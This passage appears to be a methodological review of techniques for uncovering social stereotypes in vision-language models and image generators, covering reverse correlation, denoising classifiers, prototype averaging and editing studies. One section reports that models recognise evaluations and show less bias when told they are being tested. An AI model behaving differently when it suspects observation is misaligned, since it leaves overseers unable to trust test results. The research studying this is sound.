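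The paired choices are a fairer comparison, but the model answers the same question in them as in the chains, so a difference between the two results can't be a difference between its stated and hidden stereotypes. It could arise because the chains mostly compare faces that already fit the adjective, whereas the paired choices start from random faces. The analysis of paired choices also assumed that fit rises or falls steadily along a slider, so it would miss a preference for a middle position.

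Cherep and colleagues argue that the simpler methods miss interactions between sliders. As evidence, they found that the methods disagreed more for adjectives whose sliders were more correlated in the chains' samples (a rank correlation of 0.63). Either real interactions or stuck chains could produce this pattern. If ten chains each stay near a different face, the sliders will appear correlated by chance, and the chains' medians will also be further from those of the other methods.

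The researchers didn't ask the models about groups in words in either comparison. They also didn't ask for a written description of a trustworthy person, or use the tests based on word associations, hiring decisions and story counts that now detect many unstated stereotypes. The experiments therefore can't show that those methods would have missed the recovered associations.

Other evidence suggests that models' judgements about faces are not very well hidden. Lehr and colleagues found strong biases by simply asking models to choose between two faces, and GPT-4o made similar judgements even about the faces of other primates. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked GPT and Gemini models to alter pictures of people to make them look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. The models complied more than 97% of the time for most types of request, and image classifiers could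 tell the two sets of pictures apart well above chance.

### When a model always picks its favourite

The strength of a recovered prior is meaningful only if the model chooses with the probabilities given by the Barker rule, under which a face that fits slightly better is chosen slightly more than half the time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, show that language models sometimes answer almost deterministically, and that a chain can then produce a "false prior".

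Zhu and Griffiths's main example is a coin-flipping task for GPT-4. In each round, GPT-4 received the number of heads in ten flips and predicted the number in 100 more. For the next round, a program simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias. By the twelfth round, most predictions were close to 0 or 100 heads. Zhu and Griffiths took this distribution as GPT-4's prior. Similar experiments with people had given similar results.

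But suppose that a model has no prior about coins and just scales up what it sees, so that six heads out of ten become 60 out of 100. Ten flips of a 60% coin might give seven heads, and the next ten might give eight. Once a round gives ten heads, the model predicts 100 and the chain can never leave. If ω is the number of heads in one round, the next number comes from

ω′ ~ Binomial(10, ω/10),

which has an average of ω. The average over many chains therefore never changes, although every chain eventually ends at 0 or 10. If the chains start with three heads out of ten, 30% of them will end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The result looks like a belief that coins are completely biased, but the procedure created it.

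A real prior should not depend on where the chain starts, so Cui and Yu varied the starting point. GPT-4o mini's results changed with the starting point, much as this explanation predicts. Two Claude models gave the same distribution from every start, centred on a fair coin. In the lifespan task, all six models they tested gave similar results from different starts. Whether a model behaves like a sampler therefore depends on the task as well as the model. They didn't test the original GPT-4, so the explanation for its coin results is plausible but unconfirmed.

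In an experiment with faces, if the judge is deterministic, the chain moves to the face the judge prefers most and stays there, however slight the judge's preferences are. Because only one slider changes at a time, the chain can also get stuck on a face that no single change improves, even if changing two sliders together would.

Cherep and colleagues tested their sampler on plain coloured tiles, with Qwen as the judge. The samples centred on the right colour for all eight colour names, which included "lemon" and "grass". This shows that the procedure finds good examples, but a chain that only climbed towards better examples would pass the same test.

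### Signs of climbing in the face experiments

The models' acceptance rates give some evidence that they did not always follow one fixed ranking. If a judge did, and the sliders didn't interact, it would accept a new position only if it beat all the earlier ones, which would happen for about five of a slider's 200 proposals, or 2.4%. The median acceptance rates for faces were 14% for Qwen, 15% for Gemini, 20% for Claude and 23% for GPT-5.4. But some of this randomness may not reflect how well each face fits, because a model that picks whichever face comes first when two are similar will choose randomly when the order is shuffled.

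In a variant of the experiment, however, the computer proposed a slider position near the current one instead of allowing any position. If fit changes smoothly, a tiny step should produce two almost equally good faces, and the model should accept nearly half the proposals. But the acceptance rate stayed between 5% and 15%, even when the typical step shrank to less than a tenth of the slider's range. Either the models consistently preferred one of two very similar faces, or small slider movements changed the picture abruptly. In both cases, a narrow range of samples is weak evidence that the model expects little variation.

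The ten chains for each adjective also started from different faces, which allows a version of Cui and Yu's test. The usual measure, R̂, compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. It is close to 1 when every chain covers the same range, and the colour study with GPT-4 treated values up to 1.1 as acceptable.

| Model | Median R̂ for faces | Share of sliders above 1.1 |
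|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.11 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.20 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.33 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.33 | 90% |

By that standard, most of the results for faces had not converged. An R̂ of 1.33 means that more than 40% of the variation is between chains. If the samples are about as spread out as random slider positions, the average of ten chains has a standard error of roughly 0.06. On this estimate, Gemini's 0.16 for East Asian and "attractive" is far from 0.5, but its 0.41 for "intelligent" could easily be due to chance.

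Gemini also produced the most extreme medians. Cherep and colleagues suggest that its low acceptance rates may reflect "more decisive implicit priors", but the same data could come from a model that has ordinary preferences and applies them very consistently. Agreement between chains wouldn't show which explanation is right, because if there is only one peak, climbing chains reach it from any starting point.

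The researchers also tested whether samples from one part of a chain, or from the other chains, could predict which proposals a model would accept, treating 50% accuracy as chance. But if a model accepts only 15% of proposals, a rule that always predicts rejection is right 85% of the time without using any information about the faces. Accuracy on this test has to exceed that baseline to provide much evidence about the recovered prior.

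### Methods that tolerate consistent answers

A simple check is to show a model a pair of faces that differ a lot and a pair that differ slightly, each many times with the order shuffled. If it picks the bigger smile 20 times out of 20 when the difference is large and 12 times out of 20 when it is small, its choices at least depend on the size of the difference. If it picks the bigger smile every time for both pairs, the chain's median can't measure how strong the preference is.

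Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, propose a way to make a deterministic model accept new options with the right probability. The program offers the model a bet that pays $100 if the new option is more plausible than the current one, at a random price between $0 and $100. A model that assigns this an 88% probability should take every bet that costs less than $88. Because the prices are random, it will accept 88% of the time, as the Barker rule requires, even though the price fully determines each answer.

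This worked badly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which seemed to take or refuse bets at random in a task about drawing numbers. A larger model that reasoned step by step did somewhat better because it tried to calculate the odds. There are no odds to calculate for whether a face looks criminal. A model that reasons at length may also become more careful about stereotypes, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on the word association test.

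Ordinary reverse correlation avoids the problem because it works best with a perfectly consistent judge. Cherep and colleagues could have set all ten sliders at random in both faces and estimated the weights from the models' choices. For a consistent linear judge, about 300 such pairs would recover the template with a correlation of 0.98, whereas the chains used 20,000 choices for each adjective. With a few thousand pairs, the analysis could also include the 45 pairwise products of the sliders and test for interactions directly. The chains would still have an advantage if some preferences appear only among faces that already fit the adjective well. Running both methods on the same sliders would show how often that happens.

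## Extracting prototypes from image generators

An image generator produces a picture from a description rather than choosing between pictures, so reverse correlation has no choices to analyse. To find out what a generator's typical nurse looks like, researchers can either use it to classify pictures, by testing which caption best helps it remove noise from each one, or summarise the pictures it generates, as most have done.

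### Scoring captions by denoising

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used the same predictions to classify existing pictures. If a caption describes a picture well, it should help the network predict the noise. They therefore added noise to a picture x and measured the error under each caption c:

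E(x, c) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, xₜ is the noisy picture, and ε̂ is the network's prediction. The method picks the caption with the lowest error. The error varies a lot between noise samples, but the difference between two captions' errors varies much less, so the method tests every caption on the same noise.

Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, applied this to social categories. They paired five jobs held mostly by men, such as mechanic, with five held mostly by women, such as nurse, and tested which job in each pair fitted a face better. Some faces were photographs from a research database, and the rest were portraits generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often the male-dominated job fitted better, using 100 noise samples per picture.

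| Person in the picture | Photographs | Generated portraits |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 10% | 35% |
| Black women | 27% | 39% |
| White men | 51% | 83% |
| Black men | 58% | 65% |

The gap between men and women is large, but the individual percentages are hard to interpret because some captions fit almost any portrait. For photographs of Black men, "mechanic" beat "secretary" every time but lost to "babysitter" 94% of the time. "Babysitter" beat "mechanic" at least that often for all four groups. So 50% is not a neutral baseline, and only the differences between groups are very useful for measuring bias.

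The figure was lower for White women than for Black women, but this difference may also be misleading. When the researchers used the same method to classify gender in the photographs, it correctly classified 96% of White women but only 52% of Black women. The method may have given Black women more male-dominated jobs because it misclassified many of them as men.

The gap between men and women in the photographs grew from 16 to 36 percentage points as the number of noise samples rose from 1 to 100. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that tuning the classifier for accuracy can increase its bias. A simpler explanation is that one noise sample gives a nearly random answer, which pulls every group towards 50%. More samples would then measure the same bias more precisely.

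This is still an output-level bias test, because the researchers chose the groups and jobs, and no feature of the faces varied at random. But it does show that a generator can be used as a judge.

### Choosing between two faces

Reverse correlation usually involves choosing which of two faces fits a single caption. Picking the face with the lower denoising error doesn't work, because the error depends mostly on how easy a picture is to denoise. The same picture therefore tends to have the lowest error whatever the caption. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) used this method to match a caption to one of ten similar photographs, and it was right 11% of the time, about chance.

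They solved this by measuring how much the caption helps compared with no caption at all:

fit(x, c) = E(x, no caption) − E(x, c)

Accuracy rose to 61.5%. With this correction, a generator could do a standard two-image task or give each face a score.

The amount of computing seems manageable. Li and colleagues needed 2,050 noise predictions, or 18 seconds on one graphics card, to sort a picture into one of 37 pet breeds. A two-face trial with 250 noise samples needs 1,000 predictions, because each sample is used on both faces, with and without the caption. At the same speed, 20,000 trials would take about two days. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a social category.

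Krojer and colleagues used their score to compare how well pictures of different groups fitted pleasant and unpleasant words. Stable Diffusion 2.1 favoured Christians over Muslims by 0.94 standard deviations, heterosexual over LGBT people by 0.84, and Americans over Arabs by 0.63. These biases were smaller on average than those of two versions of CLIP. Like the test with jobs, this one used fixed pictures and a list of words the researchers had chosen.

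The score may not reflect what a generator draws. Stable Diffusion XL, a newer model that the researchers expected to do better, scored below Stable Diffusion 2.1 on nearly every matching task and often gave two pictures exactly the same score. The researchers suggest that skill at drawing and skill at denoising a picture to fit a new caption may not always go together.

*Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (Liu and Soatto, 2024) compares captions more directly, by having the generator denoise the same noisy picture under two captions and measuring how far the predictions differ. The intermediate pictures also show what changes, such as spots turning into stripes when the caption switches from "Snow Leopard" to "Bengal Tiger". The study did not cover social groups, but switching from "a person" to "a criminal" could show which features the generator changes, without anyone having to list them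 beforehand.

### One picture from 1,000 starting points

Averaging a generator's drawings pixel by pixel gives a blur, because the people in them stand in different places and face different ways. Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, get a sharp picture by averaging inside the network while it draws. For each concept, the method works as follows:

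1. Start with 1,000 different samples of pure noise and one prompt, such as "Photo portrait of a soldier".
2. Run each sample through the network and record the activity H in a layer near the middle, which represents content more than exact position.
3. Average this activity over all 1,000 samples to get Ā.
4. Adjust each noisy picture z in 300 small steps to reduce ‖H(z) − Ā‖², so that its activity moves closer to the average.
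5. Let the network remove a little noise from every picture, then repeat from step 2 with a new average.

The network generates each picture in 20 denoising steps, and the alignment runs during roughly the first half. Early steps set the layout and later ones add detail, so the pictures become similar first in pose and composition, then in smaller features. By the end, all 1,000 look nearly the same, and any of them can serve as the prototype.

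Simpler versions of the method failed. Inserting the average activity directly into the network gave inconsistent results because other connections carried information around the middle layer. Calculating all the averages in advance from ordinary drawings produced corrupted images.

The full procedure takes about 10 hours per concept on one graphics card. With 5 adjustments per step instead of 300, it takes 10 minutes and gives a similar layout with less consistent detail.

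### What the prototypes looked like

Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues tested the method on 12 concepts, including people, animals, objects and abstract ideas. They compared it with two methods that build sharp prototypes from an average of finished drawings. The new method's prototypes were much more similar to each other, with an average CLIP distance of 0.03, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for the other two. They were also slightly closer to the generator's ordinary drawings (0.179, compared with 0.197 and 0.195).

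The first result is less impressive than it sounds because it compared prototypes from the same 1,000 starting points, which the method had just forced to agree. A better test is whether a fresh set of 1,000 starting points gives the same picture. Judging by eye, the researchers report that it does for most concepts, while sets of 100 gave noticeably different pictures.

The evaluation also left out the alternative of generating 1,000 pictures normally and picking the one closest to all the others. This would take far less computing and would always give a picture that the generator had actually produced.

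The results for people are mostly about gender. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a photorealistic variant of it both produced a male soldier. A pixel-art variant produced a more gender-neutral one, and an anime variant produced a female cadet. The pixel-art soldier may look more neutral because pixel art has less room for facial detail, rather than because of how the model represents soldiers.

The method also works for abstract concepts. The researchers note that pictures of "poverty", for example, are virtually impossible to line up for a pixel average. Their main abstract example is "freedom", which consistently came out as the Statue of Liberty. "Italy" became a Venice-like canal scene in every variant.

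These prototypes show what is most common but not how common it is. The researchers found that a single average leans towards the dominant form of a concept and suppresses rarer ones. The prototype for "fan", for example, showed only an electric fan. If a generator drew men in 60% of its pictures of lawyers and 95% of its pictures of soldiers, both prototypes could well be men, even though the bias for lawyers is much weaker.

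To recover the other forms, the researchers group the drawings before averaging. They either cluster them by CLIP's measurements or use a question-answering model to sort them by a chosen attribute of the people shown, such as ethnicity. They then train a small add-on for each group, because averages made without it often didn't match the group. This can reveal several typical astronauts instead of one, but the result depends on the clustering method, and the add-on changes the model under study.

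The prototypes also depend on the generator's settings. For the photorealistic variant, the researchers used the list of things to avoid recommended by its developer, which includes "ugly", "missing arms" and "missing legs". This list would make a prototype of a war veteran unlikely to show an amputation, even if the model associated veterans with amputations. The researchers also set how strongly the generator follows the prompt, and the images vary less when it follows the prompt more strongly. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how such sampling settings change the gender balance of the lawyers Stable Diffusion draws.

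### Four faces for a name

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method called prototype blending. It mainly studies whether generators have memorised the faces of public figures. When a name is unfamiliar, the generator has to make up a face, and the researchers wanted to see what it associates with that name.

Stable Diffusion XL draws four faces for a name. A second program converts each face into a point in the latent space of StyleGAN2, the face generator used in several experiments with people. StyleGAN2 then draws the face at the average of the four points. The paper shows blended faces for three names, "Zayden Chuckson", "Gertrude Schwartz" and "Mehmet Demir", and says that these reflect associations with gender, race and age. It includes no numerical test of the blends.

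Four faces are too few for a stable prototype. If faces for the same name vary independently, an average of four typically differs from the true average by half as much as a single face does. Another four could produce a visibly different person, and as with other latent-space portraits, the sharpness of the picture would hide this uncertainty. StyleGAN2's tendency to generate smiling people may also affect the result.

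The study's measure of dispersion is the average squared distance of the faces from their mean, according to a face-recognition model. Reporting it beside each blend would show whether the generator keeps drawing similar people or four quite different ones.

Blending has practical advantages over *Diffusion Mental Averages*. It needs only finished pictures, so it works with commercial generators whose internals are secret. Generating four faces takes a few seconds to a few minutes, so a few hundred faces per name would be feasible with the faster models. Each blend is also a point in a space where psychologists have already modelled traits such as trustworthiness, although it would have to use the same version of that space for their models to apply.

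### Editing the same face in two directions

Editing an existing picture gives the researcher more control, because both versions start from the same person. *Physiognomy Revisited* tested edits for sexual orientation and criminal records. For sexual orientation, the researchers took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked a GPT model and a Gemini model to make each person look gay or straight, with prompts that paired the orientation with one of four ethnic labels. They told the models not to add people, flags or symbols.

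When given a pair of photos and asked directly who was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. But Gemini carried out almost every edit and GPT between 70% and 83%, depending on the set of faces, with up to five attempts per edit.

The researchers then trained image classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones. Accuracy was 83% to 84% for Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% for GPT's, but only 50% to 53% for telling apart two sets with the same label. This is good evidence that the two requests produce systematically different pictures, and that refusals in a choice task can hide associations that affect what a model draws.

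A classifier's accuracy doesn't show which features differ between the groups of pictures. In an early version of the criminal-record experiment, classifiers reached about 97% on GPT's pictures because the model had added mugshot backgrounds and police placards. For sexual orientation, the researchers cropped the pictures to the face, and accuracy was still 85%. GPT's "gay" faces had wider and more open mouths, but accuracy was still 72% among pictures where the mouth was moderately open.

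An analysis suggested that the classifier relied mainly on skin and hair. Those are also the largest areas of a portrait, so this result does little to identify which specific features it used.

The experiment's pictures could be used for something close to reverse correlation, although the experiment itself did not use that method. A researcher could place each pair of edits in a face generator's latent space, subtract the "straight" version from the "gay" one, and average the differences over all 1,002 people. Features of the original faces would largely cancel, leaving the changes that the editing model makes consistently. The average could show an unexpected feature that a classifier's accuracy score cannot identify.

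Saravanan and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to edit portraits to show the person as a doctor or chief executive. At the default strength, CLIP classified the person's gender as changed in 48% of the edits to photographs of White women and 42% for Black women, compared with 20% for White men and 4% for Black men.

At maximum strength, the figures for women rose above 70%, and the Black faces became much lighter. But an edit that strong discards nearly all of the original picture, so the result is close to a doctor generated from scratch. The results at the default setting are better evidence that the generator changes a person's gender to fit the job.

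### Making a picture funnier

A request to edit an image can bring out stereotypes without mentioning a social group. *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni, who had noticed that ChatGPT tended to add stereotypical features when asked to make a picture funnier. In one case, a White man driving a car became an obese man in oversized glasses.

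Two assistants who didn't know the hypothesis entered 150 prompts about everyday activities and then asked for a funnier version of each picture. They repeated the process to get 600 pictures in total, which the researchers coded for race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment. Older people, heavier people and people with impaired vision became more common in the funnier versions, while women and racial minorities became less common. The shift seemed to come mainly from the image generator, DALL-E, rather than the descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for it.

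The researchers had expected the familiar racial and gender stereotypes to get stronger. They suggest that developers have corrected biases about race and gender more than biases about weight, age and disability. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one kind of edit. None of the original pictures showed a heavy person, so any request that made the people more varied would have increased the number of heavy people. Asking for "sadder" or "more dramatic" versions would show whether the change is specific to humour.

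This is also a count of outputs in categories the researchers chose. They chose weight and eyesight partly because they had already seen them change in the pictures, so they found the unexpected association by looking and then confirmed by counting that it was systematic.

### When an average is better than a count

Averaging can be useful when nobody knows what to count. In an example from Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues, the averages show that the generator draws French gardens as more geometric and English ones as more organic. A researcher could measure how geometric each garden is, but would first have to think of that measure.

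Averaging can also make a small difference easier to detect. Suppose a generator draws criminals with eyebrows that are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations heavier than other people's. Someone who saw one picture of each and judged only by the eyebrows would pick out the criminal 56% of the time. With 1,000 pictures of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.2 is easy to detect.

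A viewer might still miss such a small shift between two averaged faces. Subtracting one average from the other and exaggerating the difference, as Albohn and colleagues did with people's choices, would make the shift visible. But with only four pictures of each, the exaggerated face would mostly show chance differences.

*Diffusion Mental Averages* doesn't exaggerate differences, and it may lose small ones because it favours the dominant form of a concept. An ordinary average of several hundred faces in a latent space seems better suited to this purpose.

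Counting is better for gender, age, skin colour or any other feature a researcher can name. It gives a percentage with a margin of error and can show combinations of features that a single prototype would blend or leave out.

Another easy way to find unlisted features is to give a vision-language model two large sets of pictures and ask how they differ. None of these studies compared its averages with descriptions produced this way.

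## Whether a recovered prototype belongs to the model and predicts its behaviour

Suppose a vision-language model chooses between generated faces, and the recovered prototype of a trustworthy person is a smiling woman with earrings. The prototype might reflect what the model associates with trustworthiness, or it might come from the image generator, a mislabelled slider, the wording of the question or the model's prediction of what most people think. Even if the association is the model's own, it may not affect whom the model would recommend for a job or a flat. Each possibility is fairly simple to test, but no published study appears to have tested them all.

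### A second generator and human ratings

Repeating the experiment with another generator can test for a generator's skew, but this works badly if both were trained on similar photographs, because they may share the same skew. A 3D face model or edited photographs of real people would be a better second source than another network trained on web images. The second experiment also needs its own significance test, since half of all arbitrary directions will match by chance.

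The second generator won't have the same sliders, so researchers need to know what each slider changes. Two of the automatic labels that Cherep and colleagues used look swapped. The slider called "feminine" best matched the phrase "earrings", while the slider called "earrings" best matched "female presenting". Three of the four models raised the "feminine" slider for "trustworthy", but that result may reflect jewellery as much as gender.

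Human ratings would help here. People could compare the same face at a low and a high setting, describe the difference in their own words, then rate both versions for age, gender, ethnicity, expression and image quality. Each slider needs at least 20 starting faces, because ratings of a single face would repeat the weakness of the two-phase procedure. If the effects add up, the judge's preference for slider j is

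b_j = D_j1·w₁ + D_j2·w₂ + …

where D_jk is how much the slider changes feature k according to the raters, and w_k is how much the judge favours that feature.

Suppose the "East Asian" slider makes faces look two standard deviations more East Asian and one standard deviation younger. If a judge ignores ethnicity but gives apparent age a weight of 0.4 when rating how "hardworking" a face looks, the slider changes its rating by 2 × 0 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.4, which looks like a bias against East Asian faces. With several sliders that change age and ethnicity in different proportions, the researcher can solve for the weight of each.

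### Image order and wording

The order of two images can affect a judge's choice more than their content does. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) gave five judges 729 pairs of images, each pair with a caption that people had already used to pick the better match. Every judge favoured the image shown first. One of them picked the better image 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. Coming first added about 1.03 to the log-odds that this judge would pick an image, and being the better match added about 0.83.

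Other studies found similar effects of image order. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), swapping the images reversed 60.9% of one judge's verdicts, while simply repeating the question reversed 10.5%. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) replaced the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes to test whether the judge favoured the letter A. The judge still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

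Cherep and colleagues shuffled the order, which prevents a model's reliance on position from creating false preferences. But differences in how much each model relies on position might still partly explain why Claude's medians are milder and Gemini's are more extreme.

To measure how much the order of the faces affects the model's choice, researchers can show some pairs in both orders. They can score a pair as +1 or −1 if the model picks the same face twice, and 0 if it switches. Discarding the switched pairs would leave mostly pairs with large differences, which could make the model look more decisive than it is. Most trials should still use new pairs in random order, because repeating pairs doesn't reduce the error from sampling too few faces.

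Wording is harder to control. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open-weight models used for people with features such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an explicit instruction. Changing the framing changed the model's pronoun in about half of cases. Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced more "they" and less "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the reported bias.

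The same study found that bias tended to look larger in a model's discrete choices than in the probabilities it gave each word. Most reverse correlation experiments with models use discrete choices, so researchers should also record the probabilities where they are available. They should estimate the template separately under at least five wordings, since an average across wordings could hide disagreement between them.

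### What the instruction asks the model to report

A model asked which face looks more criminal may predict what most people would say. Researchers can test this by changing the instruction. They could ask what most people would think in one version, ask for the most accurate answer in another, and allow the answer that faces don't provide enough information in a third.

Instructions affect the results of bias tests. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from different groups equally, its average word-association bias fell from 0.40 to 0.24. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models what Chilean surnames suggested about a person's schooling. All eight answered when the prompt required an answer, but four always declined when they were allowed to. With the same option, Gemini 3.6 Flash always made an inference from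 surnames common among the Chilean elite and never from the others.

If a model's template changes when it is asked for most people's opinions instead of its own, the two questions measure different things. If the template stays the same, the model could be predicting public opinion both times or relying on the same associations itself. Testing the model on a decision that never mentions anyone's looks would be more informative.

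### Signs that the model suspects a test

A thousand questions about which face looks more criminal don't resemble ordinary use, so a model may recognise them as a test. All six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished evaluation from deployment somewhere in their internal activity. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested.

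A model's bias score can change considerably when the model suspects it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of a model evaluation. Almost all of the models then showed less bias and more often mentioned that they were being tested. Most had shown little sign of suspicion without the added sentence, which suggests that their original bias was not a reaction to being tested.

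Suspicion is therefore more likely to hide a stereotype than to create one, although it could produce a bias in the opposite direction. All four models in the face experiment raised the dark-skin slider for "hardworking". They may associate dark skin with being hardworking, or safety training may have taught them to avoid the opposite answer.

Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is not a reliable check. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen for revealing test awareness well in one model could work no better than chance in another. A better control would show the same pairs of faces with the plain question, with a note that it is a test, and within an ordinary request, such as choosing a photograph for a brochure about reliable builders.

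### How often four models agree by chance

Agreement between models might seem to rule out many of these problems. The face experiment had eight adjectives and ten sliders, which makes 80 pairs, and four judges. Suppose each judge's preference for each pair is arbitrary and independent of the others'. The chance that all four point the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8,

so they will agree on about 10 of the 80 pairs.

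More trials would not lower this number below 10, even if they made every median exact, because it is a count of coincidences between real preferences, not measurement errors. Adding models would lower it, because eight independent models would all agree on fewer than one pair.

In the published medians, all four models fall on the same side of 0.5 for about 33 pairs, far more than the 10 expected if every preference were arbitrary. If some preferences are shared and the rest are arbitrary, about 26 of the 33 are shared and about 7 are coincidences, though the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

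The result for the "East Asian" slider is weaker than it looks. The low medians from four models for four favourable adjectives are not 16 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that mainly rates whether a face makes a good impression would tend to give the same answer for all four adjectives. If every model always did so, each slider would have a 1/8 chance of producing this pattern, and there would be a 74% chance of at least one of ten sliders producing it. The models do distinguish between the adjectives, so the real figure is lower.

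The models aren't independent either. If each one follows a common tendency 80% of the time, all four will agree on about

80 × (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 33

pairs, which matches the observed number. The tendency could come from shared training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) studied bias in versions of CLIP. According to Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, it covered 131 of them and found that the choice and filtering of training data predicted bias better than a model's size or architecture did.

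If the models agree because they share training data, the association is still a property of each model. But they could also agree because they were tested with the same generator and sliders. If the "masculine" slider also makes faces blurrier, four models that tend to reject blurry pictures will agree. Agreement is therefore most informative when it persists with a second generator.

### From associations to decisions

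Cherep and colleagues did not test whether the preferences they recovered affect later decisions. The best available evidence comes from other measures of association and is mixed.

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions across 617 responses. The fitted probability of a stereotypical decision was 61% when the word-association score was 0 and 81% when it was 1. The score's correlation with decisions was 0.35 for individual prompts and 0.65 for averages over each of the 21 stereotypes. A score based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, had weaker correlations of 0.19 and 0.47.

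This is useful evidence, but the design may have strengthened the link. The researchers ran both tests in one conversation, with the word association first. A model that has just written "Ben" next to "management" may give Ben the management workshop partly because that matches its earlier answer. Running the tests in separate conversations would remove this influence. Decision bias was also lower when GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

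Abdullah X found almost no link between the status a model gives a surname and how it scores applicants with that surname. Seven of the eight models gave elite Chilean surnames significantly higher status than common ones, by as much as 62 percentage points. The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The results for the other three were less precise or close to that limit.

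The correlation between association and decision bias across the eight models was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well (the 95% interval is roughly −0.6 to 0.8). The near-zero effects on decisions are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but its decisions were practically unaffected.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. GPT-4 had little information except its own profiles of the two people, while the surname study gave models four kinds of relevant evidence about each applicant. Models also showed strong biases when choosing whom to hire from two versions of the same face, where appearance was the only information. An association probably matters most when a model has to choose and has little other information.

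Earlier research on embeddings had similarly mixed results. Abdullah X cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, in which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in applications. Ghate and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steed and colleagues, in which reducing a language model's internal bias before further training did little to make its later behaviour fairer.

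More recent studies have found stronger links in some settings. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier work used different measures for the model and the application. When it used the same measure for both, bias carried over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports stronger associations in studies that prompted models or had them write text, but says few studies had tested structured decisions. Apsel and Jones do not establish how well word-association scores correspond to outcomes in real applications.

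The strongest correlation comes from Ghate and colleagues' study of two versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2. They measured whether a picture of a person was closer to 25 positive or 25 negative words, then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the picture and averaged how positive those were. Over 114 analyses, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.83. But both measures depend on distances in the same embedding space, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The correlation shows that the bias would affect an image search that uses those distances, but not that it would affect a chat model's hiring advice.

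### Impressions inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for its associations there instead of inferring them from its choices. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) calculated bias scores from models' internal representations of concepts. For two Gemma models, these scores correlated almost perfectly with one behavioural measure of bias.

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied the impressions that three small language models form of their users. They had each model write messages from people with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained a simple classifier to recover the traits from the model's internal activity. The best classifiers were about 80% to 90% accurate for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. When a supposed user asked "What is your impression of me?", the accuracy of the models' answers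 was close to chance, mostly because the answers were nearly always positive.

The researchers then applied the classifiers to 2,000 real user messages. Messages that scored higher on warmth and competence received answers that a larger model rated as better. Messages that scored low on competence received answers with more hedging terms, such as "might" or "possibly". The expected number of hedging terms was about 2.0 to 3.3 times as high at the lowest possible competence score as at the highest, depending on the model.

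This is probably the closest evidence that an impression a model doesn't report can predict its behaviour. It doesn't show that the impression causes the behaviour. A vague message may score low on competence and also be hard to answer, and the analysis adjusted only for message and answer length. Changing the model's internal activity while keeping the message the same would be a better test.

The classifiers also revealed a social bias by assigning lower competence scores to texts in African American Language than to texts with matched content in White Mainstream English. In a comparable study of faces, researchers could train a classifier to detect "trustworthy" in a vision-language model's internal activity, then check whether the classifier agrees with a template estimated from the model's choices.

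### A worked audit

The following design tests whether reverse correlation can find an association that simpler tests miss and that affects decisions. The example category is "reliable tenant", and the decisions are about rental applications. The researchers should publish the criteria before collecting data.

The experiment shows 5,000 pairs of faces with random settings for all 64 sliders that Cherep and colleagues trained, not just the ten they picked. This avoids choosing features by hand, but it works only if the generator can combine that many sliders without distorting the faces. At the 0.7 seconds per image they report, generating the 10,000 images takes about two hours on one graphics card. For a linear judge with as much internal noise as stimulus noise, the expected correlation between the recovered template and the true one is 0.98.

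| Step | Model calls | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
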